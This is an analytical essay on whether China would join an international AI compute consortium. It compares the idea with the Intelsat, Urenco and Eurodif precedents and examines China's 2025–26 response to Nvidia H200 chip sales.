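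The proposal does more to protect the other founders from the United States. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no government could run the model alone. These measures address the fear that a supplier with a decisive lead would break its promises. As an ordinary member, China could not shut down the data centres and would hold no part of the weights. It would have a strong reason to insist on both, but Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder.

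Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap, restricted access to the project's models, a small ownership stake and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose all AI-related trade. For China, much of the incentive would therefore be to avoid a wider form of chip denial.

Intelsat is also weaker evidence than it appears, because its members were American allies that could not build a system of their own. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival network but realised they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own consortium, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, but China's AI industry is already much closer to America's than Soviet communications satellites were to American ones.

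China also could not rely on a later renegotiation as the Europeans did. Forethought's draft treaty would replace the first agreement by 2045, or five years after the project achieved AGI if that came sooner. By then the United States might be too strong to need a new bargain. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its dominance to grow.

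Another difficulty is that Intelsat shared its technical data with every member. An online comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that an AI version could share only some kinds of information. That would reduce leaks but also remove one of the main benefits European governments gained from joining Intelsat.

### Two uranium consortia as tests

Urenco and Eurodif, two European uranium enrichment companies, handled secrets and supply in opposite ways. Urenco grew out of a 1970 treaty in which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together. The partners shared the technology and built plants in their own countries, so none of them could easily be cut off from supply.

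The secrets leaked through an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at the firm in 1972, and in 1974 he helped to translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. At the end of 1975 he took designs and the names of suppliers to Pakistan, which used them to start its enrichment programme.

No member of Urenco had betrayed the others, so choosing members carefully is not enough to protect a consortium. Belfield makes a similar point about Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union inside the wartime bomb project. An AI cluster would also need outside engineers to install chips, repair cooling systems and maintain software. Khan needed years and a network of foreign suppliers to turn drawings into working machines, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run them as soon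 as the weights were on a suitable cluster.

Urenco's owners later shared centrifuges without sharing the designs. They supplied them to plants in France and the United States as "black boxes", which the operators could run but not open. A supplier could try the same with AI by sealing the hardware that holds the model weights, though China might reasonably worry about what else the hardware contained.

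Eurodif protected its technology better. France led the company, and its only plant was in France and used French technology that the other partners did not receive. Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10% in 1975, after Sweden withdrew, and lent $1 billion towards construction. Iran expected a share of the enriched uranium that matched its stake.

Iran never received any of the uranium. After the 1979 revolution, its new government stopped paying and cancelled its nuclear contracts. When Iran later asked for uranium, France refused, and the two governments argued over the loan until they settled in 1991. Iranian officials have cited the affair ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. This argument is partly one of convenience, because Iran had abandoned the contract first and had other motives for enriching. But its stake did not help once relations with France broke down,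 because the plant and the technology were both in France.

For China, a cluster in the United States would resemble Eurodif, because Beijing could own a tenth or even half of it and still lose access in a crisis. A cluster in China would solve that problem, but China could keep the chips if it left the agreement. Putting the cluster in a third country would make it harder for either side to seize, but it would also give both governments a reason to compete for influence over the host, and American companies might still control the supply of software and replacement parts.

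### How the value depends on scarcity

Shared compute is worth most to a state that has little of its own. Suppose a consortium let China use one million H100-equivalents as long as it kept to the agreed limits. The table compares this with one year's output of Chinese chips, using Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The first row shows Huawei's current position, and the others are hypothetical.

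| China's output as a share of Nvidia's | China's own output | Increase from the shared million | Part of its total that China would lose by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.88 million | 114% | 53% |
| 50% | 11.5 million | 9% | 8% |
| 90% | 20.7 million | 5% | 5% |

At 4%, China would lose over half of its total compute by leaving. At 90%, it would hardly notice the loss. To have the same leverage at 90%, the consortium would have to provide more than 20 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of Nvidia's output for the year. The inducement is easy for the supplier to provide today, but it would become too large to provide just as chip denial stopped working.

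American export controls also cause part of the shortage. If Washington lifted them, Chinese companies could buy the compute they wanted, and a place in a consortium would lose much of its appeal. The offer depends on that shortage, so it cannot replace chip denial. Beijing might see the offer as a demand that China accept limits to recover part of what the controls took away.

The offer still has some value, because China's factories would probably lag behind TSMC's for some years even without controls. A bargain that worked for five years could be useful if the parties used that time to build better verification. But negotiators would have to treat shared compute as a temporary benefit and plan what would replace it.

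Sharing compute would still have some advantages if the states were close to parity. Belfield estimates that a training run in 2030 could require tens of millions of H100-equivalents and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Two equally strong states might want to split that cost, or might prefer one joint run that both could watch over two secret ones. China would then be joining as an equal partner, which is power sharing. The saving would matter only if the agreement allowed such runs.

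### China's response to the H200

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chip gives some idea of how much foreign compute Beijing will accept. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Trump said President Xi had responded favourably. Chinese companies wanted the chip, and nobody asked China to limit its AI in return.

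When the United States formally cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January, the Chinese authorities nevertheless blocked imports without saying why or for how long. By late February, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, a US official told Congress (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). TrendForce reported that some Chinese companies later pulled back from purchases after guidance from Beijing.

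In July, China relaxed its policy to let companies apply to buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips if they explained why they needed them, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

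An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal less than a quarter of Huawei's output in 2026. If a supplier later withdrew them, China would lose less than a fifth of the combined total, not the half in the table's first row. Beijing set this ceiling while its companies were badly short of chips. If a consortium offered a million H100-equivalents, China might therefore accept only a fraction of them.

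The commercial explanation is that Beijing was protecting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Chipmakers improve by selling to demanding customers, and those customers would probably have chosen Nvidia. LexisNexis carried a January report that the government was trying to balance strong demand for AI chips against the needs of its own industry. Bresnick reports that officials told AI companies to run their models on Chinese chips while the government considered allowing H200s for advanced research. Officials also told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers.

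Beijing also had security reasons for caution. Tom's Hardware reported that the American conditions required each H200 to pass through the United States on its way to China, and that Nvidia offered optional software that could confirm a chip's location. Chinese officials could suspect that such chips might also report on their users or stop working on command. The larger worry was dependence. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim of selling the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Rhodium Group argued at the time that Chinese companies would buy such chips and keep investing in Huawei's because they expected another crackdown.

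Rhodium Group also pointed out that if Washington allows exports of better chips whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing has another reason to improve them. A consortium that raised its offer as China caught up would create the same incentive.

The terms of the August imports fit the commercial explanation somewhat better. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington had licensed up to about 100,000 H200s for each company, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. The United States can more easily cut off or monitor chips in foreign data centres. If Beijing had feared that above all, it would probably have tried harder to stop Chinese companies from using chips there. Keeping the chips abroad protected Huawei's home market, though it also kept them out of Chinese networks.

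A third possibility, mentioned in a Reuters report relayed by TradingPedia (2026), is that Beijing used the restrictions as leverage in talks with Washington. If so, the refusal was partly a bargaining position, and China might accept more compute on better terms. The H200 was also an older chip, so a refusal to buy many of them does not prove that Beijing would turn down a share in the world's most advanced cluster.

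On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company itself had stopped shipping the chips to China after sales of $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is far more than the first 20,000 chips could have cost, so deliveries had evidently grown. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. Washington had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), and Nvidia's business in China was already under heavy scrutiny.

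Whatever the reason, a Chinese official who had warned against relying on the H200 could now say that the supply had lasted about four months. The companies that received chips in China can keep using them. If they had rented the same capacity on an American cluster, they could have lost all of it that day. Beijing therefore has good reason to ask for chips located in China, the form of shared compute that would be hardest for an American government to take back.
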